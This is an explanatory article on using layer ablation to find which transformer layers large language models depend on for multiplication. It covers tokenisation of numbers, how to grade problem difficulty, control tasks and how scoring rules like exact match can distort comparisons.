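# Which layers of a language model does multiplication depend on? Layer ablation on arithmetic of rising difficulty

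## How a language model multiplies without writing steps, and what removing a layer tests

A large language model is a program that takes in text and outputs a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, several dozen in a mid-sized model. The layers share one structure but have different weights, the numbers learned in training. In layer ablation, researchers find out what a layer does by switching it off, leaving the rest alone, and checking which abilities the model has lost. Multiplication suits this method because every problem has exactly one right answer and longer numbers make harder problems.

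A language model can multiply by writing out partial products line by line or by giving the answer immediately. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case "mental math", meaning calculation by predicting the next token, with no written reasoning. Ablation experiments on arithmetic mostly use this case, because written steps would let the model keep intermediate results in the text instead of within its layers.

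### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the model runs, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has an ID number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this ID to look up the token's vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, in an embedding table (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

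A layer consists of an attention step and an MLP step (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). For each position, the attention step computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. The MLP step processes each position separately and adds the result to that same position. Attention is therefore the only way information can move between tokens, such as from the 47 to the equals sign in the prompt "47 × 86 =".

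Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the update for layer l, which in slightly simplified notation is:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream that enters layer l, and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Layer numbers start at 0, so a model with L layers ends with h(L). A final step normalises h(L), computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

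Each layer only adds to the stream, so h(L) equals the original embedding plus the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs. Deleting one term from that sum still leaves a vector of the right shape to pass on. The layers run once each in a fixed order, which limits how many steps can build on one another before the model outputs a token.

### Following "47 × 86 =" through the model

The correct answer is 4042. The model produces its answer from left to right, one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through all the layers. The first answer token is computed from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, here the equals sign. The program running the model then appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

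This order is awkward for multiplication because the model has to output the leading digit first, and that digit depends on nearly the whole problem. On paper, we start from the right, multiplying 7 × 6 to get 42, then writing the 2 and carrying the 4. The largest partial product, 40 × 80 = 3200, starts with 3, but adding the two cross products, 40 × 6 = 240 and 7 × 80 = 560, brings the total to 4000, so the leading digit is 4. The final 2 depends only on the 7 and the 6, but the model outputs it last.

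None of the four partial products appears in the text, so if the model computes them, they exist only as patterns in its internal vectors. It may not compute them, since nothing in training forces a network to use the school method. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks multiplication by a single digit into subtasks, including working out the carry from the previous digit, and reports that transformers learn each answer digit "semi-independently". That would fit several partly separate calculations better than one procedure that runs from right to left.

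Later passes also receive the first digits of the answer as input, but these digits don't show the intermediate steps used to compute them.

### How tokenisers split numbers

The number of passes an answer takes depends on the tokeniser. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), newer versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight models, have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, while Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token. Google's Gemma also gives each digit its own token, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists "split digits" among its tokeniser's features. For numbers above 999, Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on attaching a calculator to that model. The product 4042 becomes two tokens, "404" and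 "2".

| Problem | Product | Answer tokens in Llama 3 | Passes in Llama 3 | Passes in Qwen or Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 56 | 56 | 1 | 2 |
| 23 × 41 | 943 | 943 | 1 | 3 |
| 47 × 86 | 4042 | 404, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 123 × 456 | 56088 | 560, 88 | 2 | 5 |
| 4731 × 8652 | 40932612 | 409, 326, 12 | 3 | 8 |

The split between the families has lasted. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8 still uses one token per digit, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, another recent open-weight model, uses groups of up to three digits. Older systems were less consistent. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that in GPT-3, 710 might have its own token and 711 might not, so two numbers of the same length could be split differently.

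This difference matters for an ablation experiment in at least two ways. Llama's first pass on 47 × 86 must determine the thousands, hundreds and tens digits together, because all three are in the token "404", while Qwen's first pass must determine only the thousands digit. A layer that looks essential in one model's first pass may therefore do a different job from its counterpart in the other. The number of passes also affects the chance of a mistake. If, with some layer removed, each pass in both models still gave the right token 90% of the time, independently of the other passes, Llama would get 81% of such four-digit products fully right and Qwen about 66%.

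Token boundaries can also cause errors. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. When the sum was longer than either of the numbers added, accuracy fell to 8.25%, and in nearly all the failures the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The second token begins at the fourth digit. In their main comparison, using commas to force grouping from the right raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. These tests used addition on a 2023 model, so the figures are dated, but a wrong fourth digit in a product could just as well come from the grouping as from the multiplication.

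Many researchers avoid the problem by using only answers that fit into one token. Mamidanna and colleagues drew operands from 0 to 100 and kept the problems whose answer lay between 0 and 999. This keeps the experiments clean, but it excludes more than four in five pairs of two-digit numbers, including 47 × 86. Their method also requires each number to be a single token, so it would have to be extended to work on Qwen and Gemma.

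### Taking a layer out

Ablating a component means removing or replacing its output to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest way to ablate a whole layer is to skip it. Csordás and colleagues do this by setting h(s+1) equal to h(s), so that the stream passes through layer s unchanged. Other methods substitute an average output, and the choice of method can affect the result. The layers after s still run, but on an altered stream, so a drop in accuracy reflects both the missing output and any errors its absence causes in later layers.

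A layer sweep repeats this for every layer in turn. The researcher first runs the intact model on a set of problems and records its accuracy, then repeats the run with only layer 0 removed, then with only layer 1 removed, and so on through the last layer. A model with 32 layers needs 33 runs, and the result is a curve with one accuracy figure per layer. Suppose the intact model solves 90 problems out of 100, removing most layers leaves it solving between 80 and 90, and removing layer 20 leaves it solving 3. Layer 20 then "gates" the task, which means only that accuracy collapses when the layer is removed.

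These experiments require access to the vectors between layers, so they use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies that sell access to closed models generally let outsiders only send text in and get text back. Singh and Strouse could not even choose the tokens directly, so they used commas instead. With open weights, the main obstacle is hardware, and shared tools help with that. Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B through NNsight and NDIF, a software library and a research service for working with model internals. Developers keep releasing new open models, including the Gemma 4 family, which ranges from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Outsiders can't use ablation to check whether findings on models of this size carry over to the largest closed ones.

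### Needing a layer is not the same as multiplying in it

The inference from "accuracy collapses without layer 20" to "layer 20 does the multiplication" conflates three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model needs the layer. A sweep tests this directly, but a model might need a layer for many reasons other than multiplying. The layer might carry the operands to the equals sign, register that the operator is × and not +, or keep the stream within the range that later layers can handle. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the attention step of layer 0 in LLaMA 3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, led to wrong answers on 95.7% of arithmetic prompts. Yet where the intermediate result of the calculation could be read inside the model, it appeared only in layers 16 to 27. The model needs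 layer 0, but there is no sign that the calculation happens there.

A different claim is that a specified set of layers is sufficient for a task. To test it, researchers keep the chosen parts of the model and disable the rest. They then measure faithfulness, which is the altered model's accuracy on the problems that the intact model answers correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues built such a reduced version of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Up to layer 14, they replaced each token's vector with an average that carried no information about the other tokens in the problem. The last token could receive information from the others only in layers 15 and 16. They designed this version on sums of the form A + B + C, where its faithfulness was 99.5%. On A × B, its faithfulness was 71.0%, and the same design in Llama-3.1-8B reached only 50.3%. Multiplication therefore seems to depend on something that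 the reduced version leaves out. Even the addition result does not show that layers 15 and 16 are sufficient by themselves, because the fifteen layers above them were still running.

Tests of which layers are necessary can also disagree with tests of which are sufficient. Mamidanna and colleagues cut the last token's attention to the rest of the problem in one layer at a time, leaving Llama-3-8B otherwise intact. Cutting it in layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and cutting it in layer 13 hurt problems such as A − B − C. But their reduced version of the model, in which layer 13 passes on nothing specific to the problem, had a faithfulness of 99.5% on those same problems. They left the discrepancy for later work. It suggests that layer 13 can be necessary in the full model but unnecessary in one that has also been altered elsewhere, so anyone who claims a layer is necessary should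 describe what else was running.

The strongest claim is that the layer performs the multiplication, meaning that it takes in information about the operands and outputs the product, or some part of the product that was not there before. Neither kind of ablation can establish this. Establishing it requires methods that examine the model's internal values, such as copying them from one run into another (activation patching) or applying the output step to a middle layer (the logit lens). In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, for example, some of the attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) that mattered most for A + B + C each concentrated on a single operand, which looks more like delivering the numbers than adding them. There may also be no single layer that multiplies. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of a product starts as a rough magnitude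 and only later becomes exact, which would spread the work over many layers.

One of three questions to answer about multi-digit multiplication is which late layers (those in the second half of the stack) gate it. Late layers are of particular interest because Csordás and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.1 70B, they matter for the next token but have little effect on the tokens after it. A late layer that gates multiplication might be where the model computes the product, or it might only put a nearly finished answer into its final form.

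Another question is whether the critical layers change with difficulty. If a model handles longer numbers by chaining more steps together, more layers should become critical as digits are added, or the critical layers should sit later in the stack. If it runs the same sequence of steps on every problem, the same layers should be critical for easy and hard products, and the model should fail more often on the hard ones. The remaining question is how much either pattern would prove about where the multiplication happens.

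## Choosing problems of rising difficulty

Testing whether the critical layers change as multiplication gets harder requires groups of problems that differ in difficulty and little else. The problems in each group, or difficulty level, share a stated property, usually the number of digits in each operand. Digit count is easy to control, but it is only a rough measure of how much a model has to compute before it can answer.

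### The column rule

Long multiplication applies the same rule to every column. Number the digits of each operand from the right, starting at 0, so that in 47 the digit a(0) is 7 and a(1) is 4. The total for column k of the answer is:

t(k) = the sum of all a(i)·b(j) with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

The last digit of t(k) goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 47 × 86:

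| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From the bottom row up, the written digits are 4042.

The number of partial products grows with the square of the operands' length, from four for two-digit operands to sixteen for four-digit operands. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which describes a generator of graded algebra problems, gives this growth as the reason models have more trouble with long multiplications than with long additions. Longer operands also produce larger carries. When we add two numbers, no column carries more than 1, but in 99 × 99 the tens column totals 170 and carries 17, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?*, a study of multiplication errors in small open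 models.

### How a small transformer learned the rule

A transformer can learn to do all this without writing any steps, but ordinary training may not teach it to. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. One model was trained only on problems and their answers, which they call standard fine-tuning. The other learned by implicit chain of thought. Its training examples initially included the partial products and running sums, and the researchers deleted eight more tokens of this working after each pass through the data. By the end of training, it too produced the answer directly from the operands.

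Both models trained on 80,800 examples and wrote numbers with the lowest digit first, which suits the column rule. The model trained by implicit chain of thought got 100% of 1,000 new problems right. The standard model got about 1% right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A standard model with 12 layers did no better.

In layer 0 of the successful two-layer model, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each operand, and stores a weighted sum of their vectors at the current token position. The sum identifies the pair and therefore its product. In layer 1, when the model is about to output digit k, the heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs for column k. Column 2, for example, needs a(2)·b(0), a(1)·b(1) and a(0)·b(2), plus the carry from column 1. The model stores the first pair at the position of b(0) and the other two at the position of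 b(2).

Bai and colleagues checked this by changing one operand digit at a time and measuring the effect on the score of each answer digit. In the successful model, the scores of the middle digits responded to the operand digits that the column rule requires, while in the standard model they often did not. They also trained probes to recover the column total t(k) from a layer's activations. Probes are small classifiers or regressions, and they were much more accurate on the successful model.

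The standard model learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first, then column 2, and never learned columns 3 to 6. Its training had settled on a partial solution that small adjustments could not improve. When the researchers added a second training target, predicting t(k) at every answer digit, a two-layer model reached 99% without seeing written steps. Two layers are therefore enough for the task, and the standard model failed because of how it learned.

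*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the usual view that multiplication inherently requires combining distant digits. It argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in one row, and that a model with 321 parameters can multiply in local steps on a two-dimensional grid. That may be right about multiplication, but language models receive numbers as a single row of tokens, so they still have to combine distant digits.

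Bai and colleagues' model only did multiplication, so a large language model may well use another method. Their model is still a useful example for ablation. Removing layer 0 would leave layer 1 with no stored pairs to retrieve, and removing layer 1 would leave the pairs unused. Removing either layer would therefore stop the model from multiplying, even though neither does the whole multiplication.

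### Which digits are hardest

The middle digits were also the hardest for two much larger models. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers, with spaces between the digits so that each digit was its own token. Accuracy exceeded 95% on the first and last answer digits but fell to about 10% in the middle.

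Their explanation is that some answer digits depend on fewer input digits than others. In 48 × 39 = 1872, the final 2 follows from 8 × 9 alone. The leading 1 is also easy, because any number in the forties times any number in the thirties gives a four-digit product that starts with 1. But the 7 requires 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 8 × 9. Models first learn the rules that use few input digits and may never learn the rest.

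The last digit is not always easy, however. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral-7B without fine-tuning, with two worked examples before each problem. On 592 × 392 = 232064, the Llama models predicted the first digit correctly and with high confidence, perhaps because they in effect rounded the problem to 600 × 400. They produced the final 4 in only about 20% of samples, even though it depends only on 2 × 2. At that point they most often ended the answer instead, so some of the errors may have come from losing track of its length.

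Supplying the correct earlier digits helped, although the last digit does not depend on them mathematically. On products of two five-digit numbers, the average probability of the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 in Llama 2 13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 in Mistral-7B. Each average covers only ten problems.

These two results are compatible because fine-tuning gave Deng and colleagues' models thousands of chances to learn the last-digit rule, and Gambardella and colleagues did not report on the middle digits. Newer models also fail differently in different columns. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns they examined, most errors were off by one instead. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B did not show the parity pattern. Removing a layer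 might therefore cause errors in one column but not another, and the affected column could differ between model families.

### Why digit count is a rough measure

Problems of the same length can differ in how many columns carry, how many digits are zero and whether a shortcut exists. All the problems below have two-digit operands. The last column gives the "arithmetic load" proposed in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026), which multiplies the total number of digits in the operands by the number of non-zero digits.

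| Problem | Product | Columns that carry | Arithmetic load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 23 | 276 | 0 | 16 |
| 51 × 31 | 1581 | 1 | 16 |
| 47 × 60 | 2820 | 2 | 12 |
| 49 × 51 | 2499 | 2 | 16 |
| 47 × 86 | 4042 | 3 | 16 |

Load predicts accuracy fairly well over a wide range of problems. Balter and colleagues tested models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and xAI and found that accuracy was often near zero above a load of 100, which is the load of multiplying two five-digit numbers with no zero digits. More detailed counts that included carries predicted accuracy only slightly better.

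Carries matter more when length is fixed. Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of carrying columns rose, at every operand size that had enough no-carry problems to compare. The two findings are consistent if length explains most of the difference between very short and very long problems, and carries explain some of what remains.

More carries do not always make a problem harder, though. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models wrote out their arithmetic and were most accurate (96.8% to 100%) on problems with a carry through every digit. They were least accurate (65.6% to 73.8%) on problems that looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but did not. Problems built around one property can share a regular pattern that makes them easy.

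Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, measured how often Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved chains of additions and subtractions, rather than multiplication, when it wrote out its steps. They varied the number of terms and the number of digits in each term, and accuracy fell steadily as either increased. The model solved 93% of chains with three terms of three digits, 56% with six terms of six digits and 7% with ten terms of ten digits.

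Hiss and colleagues then looked for other causes of difficulty among 2,955 chains with six terms of six digits. The share of additions, the average size of the numbers and the largest intermediate result explained little, with solve rates between 55% and 63% in every group. This is weak evidence against using the number of carries to measure difficulty, because they used the size of the numbers as a stand-in for carries, and 500,000 + 400,000 has large operands but no carry. Results on written additions are also little evidence about products that a model has to give immediately.

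Longer problems are not reliably harder. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the most capable models available does not always fall as long additions get longer. Some errors recurred at regular intervals as the numbers grew, and the paper suggests tokenisation may be the cause. The safest approach is to define levels by number of digits and carries, then measure how hard each level is for the intact model.

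### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The simplest design compares products of two-digit, three-digit and four-digit operands. Moving up a level adds partial products, carries and answer digits at once, and a longer answer has more digits to get wrong under exact-match scoring. If a layer matters more at the higher level, this design can't show which of these changes is responsible.

An alternative is to fix the operand length and vary the carries, but this can also change the length of the answer. The product of two two-digit numbers has a fourth digit only if column 2 carries. Every no-carry problem therefore has a three-digit answer, which is one token in Llama 3, while most high-carry problems have four-digit answers, which are two tokens. An apparent carry effect may therefore disappear when the comparison includes only four-digit products. Comparing 51 × 31 with 47 × 86 avoids this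 problem because both products have four digits, while the first has one carrying column and the second has three. The match still isn't perfect, because three of the four partial products in 51 × 31 are multiplications by 1.

Token boundaries can also produce a false difficulty effect. If accuracy drops much more in Llama than in Qwen when answers grow from three digits to four, the extra token in Llama's answer is a likely cause. Choosing answers with the same number of tokens at each level helps, but limits how large the operands can get.

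Problems with round or near-round operands need separate treatment because a model can solve 47 × 60 with fewer partial products and 49 × 51 as 50² − 1. If a hard level includes such problems, they may be the ones the model still solves after an ablation, making the damage look milder than it is. Researchers can check whether the problems still solved contain many zeros and near-round operands. They can exclude these problems or give them their own level. Balter and colleagues gave them their own level, using templates that fix the positions of the zeros so that the number of non-zero digits varies while the length stays the same.

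There are only 81 single-digit products without zeros, so a model has probably memorised them. A sweep on this level may therefore identify layers that recall facts. If its curve looks more like the one for factual questions than the one for longer products, memorisation is a good explanation. The level is still worth including, as long as its results aren't assumed to hold for four-digit multiplication.

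### Avoiding the floor and the ceiling

If the intact model fails nearly every problem in a level, removing a layer cannot make it much worse, which is called a floor effect. Bolton and colleagues gave Gemma-4-E2B 1,000 problems that multiplied a three-digit number by a four-digit number, and the model got eight right (0.8%). A layer sweep on that level would show accuracy near zero whichever layer was removed, so every layer would look unimportant.

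If the problems are too easy, a ceiling effect can hide a layer's contribution. For example, if removing a layer cuts the probability of the correct token from 99% to 60%, a model that always outputs its most probable token will still answer correctly. Accuracy stays at 100% even though the layer was contributing a lot. When accuracy stays near 100% after removing almost any single layer, the model may have capacity to spare on easy problems.

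Both effects can create a false difference between levels. If removing a layer divided the odds of a correct answer by nine at every level, accuracy would fall from 99% to about 92% on an easy level and from 50% to 10% on a medium one. The layer would seem to matter far more for the medium problems, although the damage measured in odds was identical.

The useful range of difficulty depends on the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, while even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones, so its experiments used four-digit problems. Gemma-4-E2B would fail almost all of those, since it solved only 2.6% of three-digit products and 40% of two-digit ones. A short trial with the intact model can show which levels give an accuracy between, say, 30%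 and 90%. The exact limits matter less than having several levels where accuracy is well below 100% and far enough above 0% to fall.

Some researchers keep only problems that the intact model solves, so that every level starts at 100%. This removes floor effects, but it also changes the mix of problems. If the model solves a quarter of a hard level, those problems probably have fewer carries and more shortcuts than the rest. Researchers can check for this by comparing the carries and zeros in the retained problems with those in the full level.

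### How many problems to use

If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy on 100 problems will fall within about ten percentage points of that figure 95% of the time. The margin is about 31 points with ten problems and about three with 1,000. A small sample produces a jagged curve whose peaks and dips move when the researcher draws new problems.

Bolton and colleagues used all 8,991 problems up to two digits by two digits, and random samples of 1,000 to 3,000 for each larger size. This is a good approach for a layer sweep, though it takes some computing time. Sweeping a 32-layer model with 1,000 problems at each of four difficulty levels requires 132,000 answers, including those from the intact model.

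Every run should use the same problems, so that the researcher can count the answers that changed from right to wrong instead of comparing two separate samples. It also helps to find the critical layer with one half of the problems and measure its effect with the other half. Using the same problems for both would make the largest drop among 32 layers look bigger than it is, because the search favours layers whose measured drops were enlarged by chance. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) split their problems this way in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using 100 to search for individual units that matter for arithmetic and 100 to test them.

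### Wording and worked examples

The prompt should make the intact model give the answer immediately, and it should be the same at every difficulty level. Bolton and colleagues used only the operands, a multiplication sign and an equals sign, and allowed at most ten new tokens. Models trained for conversation often need an instruction as well. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* used an instruction that ended with "just the number", and for one Qwen model added a prefix that turns off written reasoning.

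If the model writes out its steps anyway, accuracy on long products will be surprisingly high and the outputs will contain intermediate results. A token limit prevents most of this, but a limit that is too low would cut off correct answers, and only at the highest difficulty level. There, the product of two five-digit numbers can have ten digits, which take ten tokens in Qwen, plus any for spaces or commas.

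Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give. Gambardella and colleagues matched their examples to the operand lengths of each test problem. This matters because a model may give a short answer after seeing an example with one. Examples also add numbers that an ablated model can copy. If ablation makes the model repeat a product from an example, the layer may have helped it distinguish the current problem from the examples rather than multiply. The wrong outputs are therefore worth reading along with the accuracy figures.

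A result from one wording may not hold for another, so testing a second wording is a sensible check. Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced model, for example, failed on word problems and code. Naganna and colleagues presented the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems.

### Control tasks

If multiplication depends on a layer, everything else the model does may depend on it too. We can test this by running the same ablation sweep on control tasks, which share some of multiplication's requirements but involve no multiplying.

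| Control task | Example | What a collapse would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a number as long as the product | Repeat 4042 | The model needs the layer to read or output digits |
| Addition with the same answer | 1876 + 2166 = | The model needs the layer for arithmetic more generally, or for reading and writing numbers |
| Factual question | The largest planet is | The layer has a general role in producing text |

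The addition in the table has the same answer as 47 × 86, so both problems require the same output tokens, but the addition has longer operands. The problem 47 + 86 has the same operands as the multiplication but a shorter answer, 133, so a careful experiment includes both kinds of addition.

A control task can also be so easy that the model scores near 100% on it. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, GPT-4, a closed model from 2023, scored 99% to 100% on additions of every length from one to five digits. Its multiplication accuracy fell from 99% to 82%, 43%, 13% and 5% over the same lengths. If someone could remove a layer from that model, three-digit multiplication could easily collapse while three-digit addition stayed near 100%, even if the layer contributed equally to both. A harder addition task, with longer numbers or more terms,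 is a fairer control if the intact model solves it about as often as the multiplications.

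## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

A layer sweep produces one accuracy figure per layer, and the scoring rule can change which layers stand out. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. When they scored the models by the probabilities assigned to the answers, mainly the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops. MMLU is not an arithmetic test, but scoring multiplication requires the same choice between reading probabilities and reading written answers.

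### Five scoring rules

The table below lists answers an altered model might give to 47 × 86. The first-token column uses Llama's tokenization, which splits the correct product, 4042, into "404" and "2".

| Answer | Exact match | First token | Digits right, aligned from the right | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4042 | right | right | 4 of 4 | 0% |
| 4049 | wrong | right | 3 of 4 | 0.17% |
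| 4039 | wrong | wrong | 2 of 4 | 0.07% |
| 5042 | wrong | wrong | 3 of 4 | 24.7% |
| 404 | wrong | right | 0 of 4 | 90.0% |

**Exact match** counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) used it in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* to test Qwen2 models and the older GPT-J on every pair of operands from 0 to 299. But it gives no partial credit, so 4039 scores the same as a random wrong number. It also misses damage that makes the model less confident without changing its answer.

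**First-token scoring** needs only one pass through the model. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time and tested each altered model on 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked whether the correct digit was the most probable next token. The model didn't have to write anything longer, so a drop in accuracy pointed to the arithmetic rather than to a general difficulty in producing text.

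First-token scoring checks only the leading digits of longer products, so 4049 counts as correct for Llama. It would also have accepted nearly all the wrong sums that Singh and Strouse found, because the errors began in the second token. With single-token answers, such as those Mamidanna and colleagues used, first-token scoring and exact match give the same result.

Digit-by-digit scoring can show which digit positions an ablation affects. The researcher appends the correct product to the prompt and, in a single pass, reads the model's prediction at each answer position, so each prediction is based on the correct earlier digits. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the answer it generates on its own will be right exactly when all these predictions are right, including the prediction that the number ends.

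Giving the model the correct earlier digits hides how one error leads to others. Gambardella and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B assigned to the correct last digit, with and without the earlier digits supplied. Supplying them raised the probability only from 0.78 to 0.82 for two-digit operands, but much more for five-digit operands. A model can also predict most digits correctly and still get most answers wrong. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), one type of small model trained on addition predicted 85.4% of tokens correctly on one test but got only 44.3% of the sums right. Another type predicted about a third of the tokens correctly and got no sums right.

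Researchers who compare digits in freely written answers must also choose how to align them. *Number Cookbook* (2024) aligns whole numbers from the right and counts missing digits as errors, so the truncated answer 404 gets no credit. Aligning from the left would count three of the four digits as correct. *Number Cookbook* also reports the difference in length separately, which makes truncated answers easy to spot.

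**The probability of the correct token** can reveal damage before the answer changes. Shrestha and colleagues reported the change in its logarithm along with accuracy. Problems that the intact model was already failing can dominate the average of this change, because a fall from 10% to 0.1% changes the natural logarithm by 4.6, while a fall from 99% to 60% changes it by only 0.5. The probability can also fall because the model now puts a space before the number, even if the number is right.

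**Distance from the true product** shows whether the model still gets the rough size right. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) used relative error alongside exact match for this reason, but noted that it favours the leading digits, so an error in the last digit barely changes the score. A model that writes 40424042 instead of 4042 has a relative error of 1,000,000%, which could dominate the average over a hundred problems, so the median is safer.

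For a layer sweep, exact match is the best main score because it measures whether the model can still multiply. Digit-by-digit scores and probabilities help explain a drop in exact match.

### Why longer products look more fragile

Exact match has a trap for anyone comparing difficulty levels. Suppose that after an ablation each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others. The first digit is right with probability p, the first two with probability p × p, and all k digits with probability:

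exact match = p^k

The table assumes that removing a layer lowers the accuracy of every digit from 99% to 90%.

| Digits in the product | Exact match, intact | Exact match, layer removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 66% | 30 points |
| 6 | 94% | 53% | 41 points |
| 8 | 92% | 43% | 49 points |

The layer appears to matter more for longer products, although the damage to each digit is identical.

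In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this formula to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer), the improvement was smooth. This distance is roughly k(1 − p), so dividing it by k removes most of the effect of length.

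Not every sharp change comes from the scoring rule. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reviewed the dispute in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and concluded that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but leave others. A collapse in a layer sweep may also be real, and the digit scores can help show whether it is.

The formula is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because digits are not independent. Some positions, especially the middle ones, are harder than others. If the four digits of a product are right with probabilities of 99%, 60%, 60% and 99%, their average is 79.5%. Raising that average to the fourth power predicts an exact-match rate of 40%, but multiplying the four probabilities gives 35%.

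Errors can also cluster in the same answers. If an ablation makes every digit wrong in 10% of problems and leaves the rest unchanged, digit accuracy and exact match are both 90%, whatever the length of the answer. In that case, a larger drop on longer products can't be due to the number of digits.

Exact match also depends on how many tokens the answer takes, because the model outputs tokens rather than digits. Llama's tokens hold up to three digits, so at 90% accuracy per token, its exact match would be 81% on both four-digit and six-digit products and 73% on eight-digit ones. But a three-digit token is probably harder to get right than a single digit, so the per-token accuracy p may differ between the model families.

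Digit accuracy is therefore worth measuring directly instead of inferring from exact match. If exact match after the ablation is 66% on four-digit products and 43% on eight-digit ones, but digit accuracy is 90% on both, these results are no evidence that the layer matters more for longer products. If digit accuracy is 90% on the short products and 70% on the long ones, answer length alone does not explain the difference. The comparison also needs the intact model's digit accuracy, which may already be lower on the long products.

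Summarising accuracy across levels as a single slope has similar problems. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) fits straight lines to accuracy as the number of digits rises, and warns that different starting accuracies and floor or ceiling effects can change the slope. Comparing log-odds is another way to handle different starting accuracies.

### Faithfulness and its selection effect

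Faithfulness, the altered model's accuracy on the problems that the intact model solves, is a conditional probability:

faithfulness = (problems both models get right) ÷ (problems the intact model gets right)

Suppose the intact model solves 80 problems out of 100 and the altered model solves 60, of which 50 are among the original 80. Accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, and faithfulness is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. The ten problems that only the altered model solves are not included in faithfulness.

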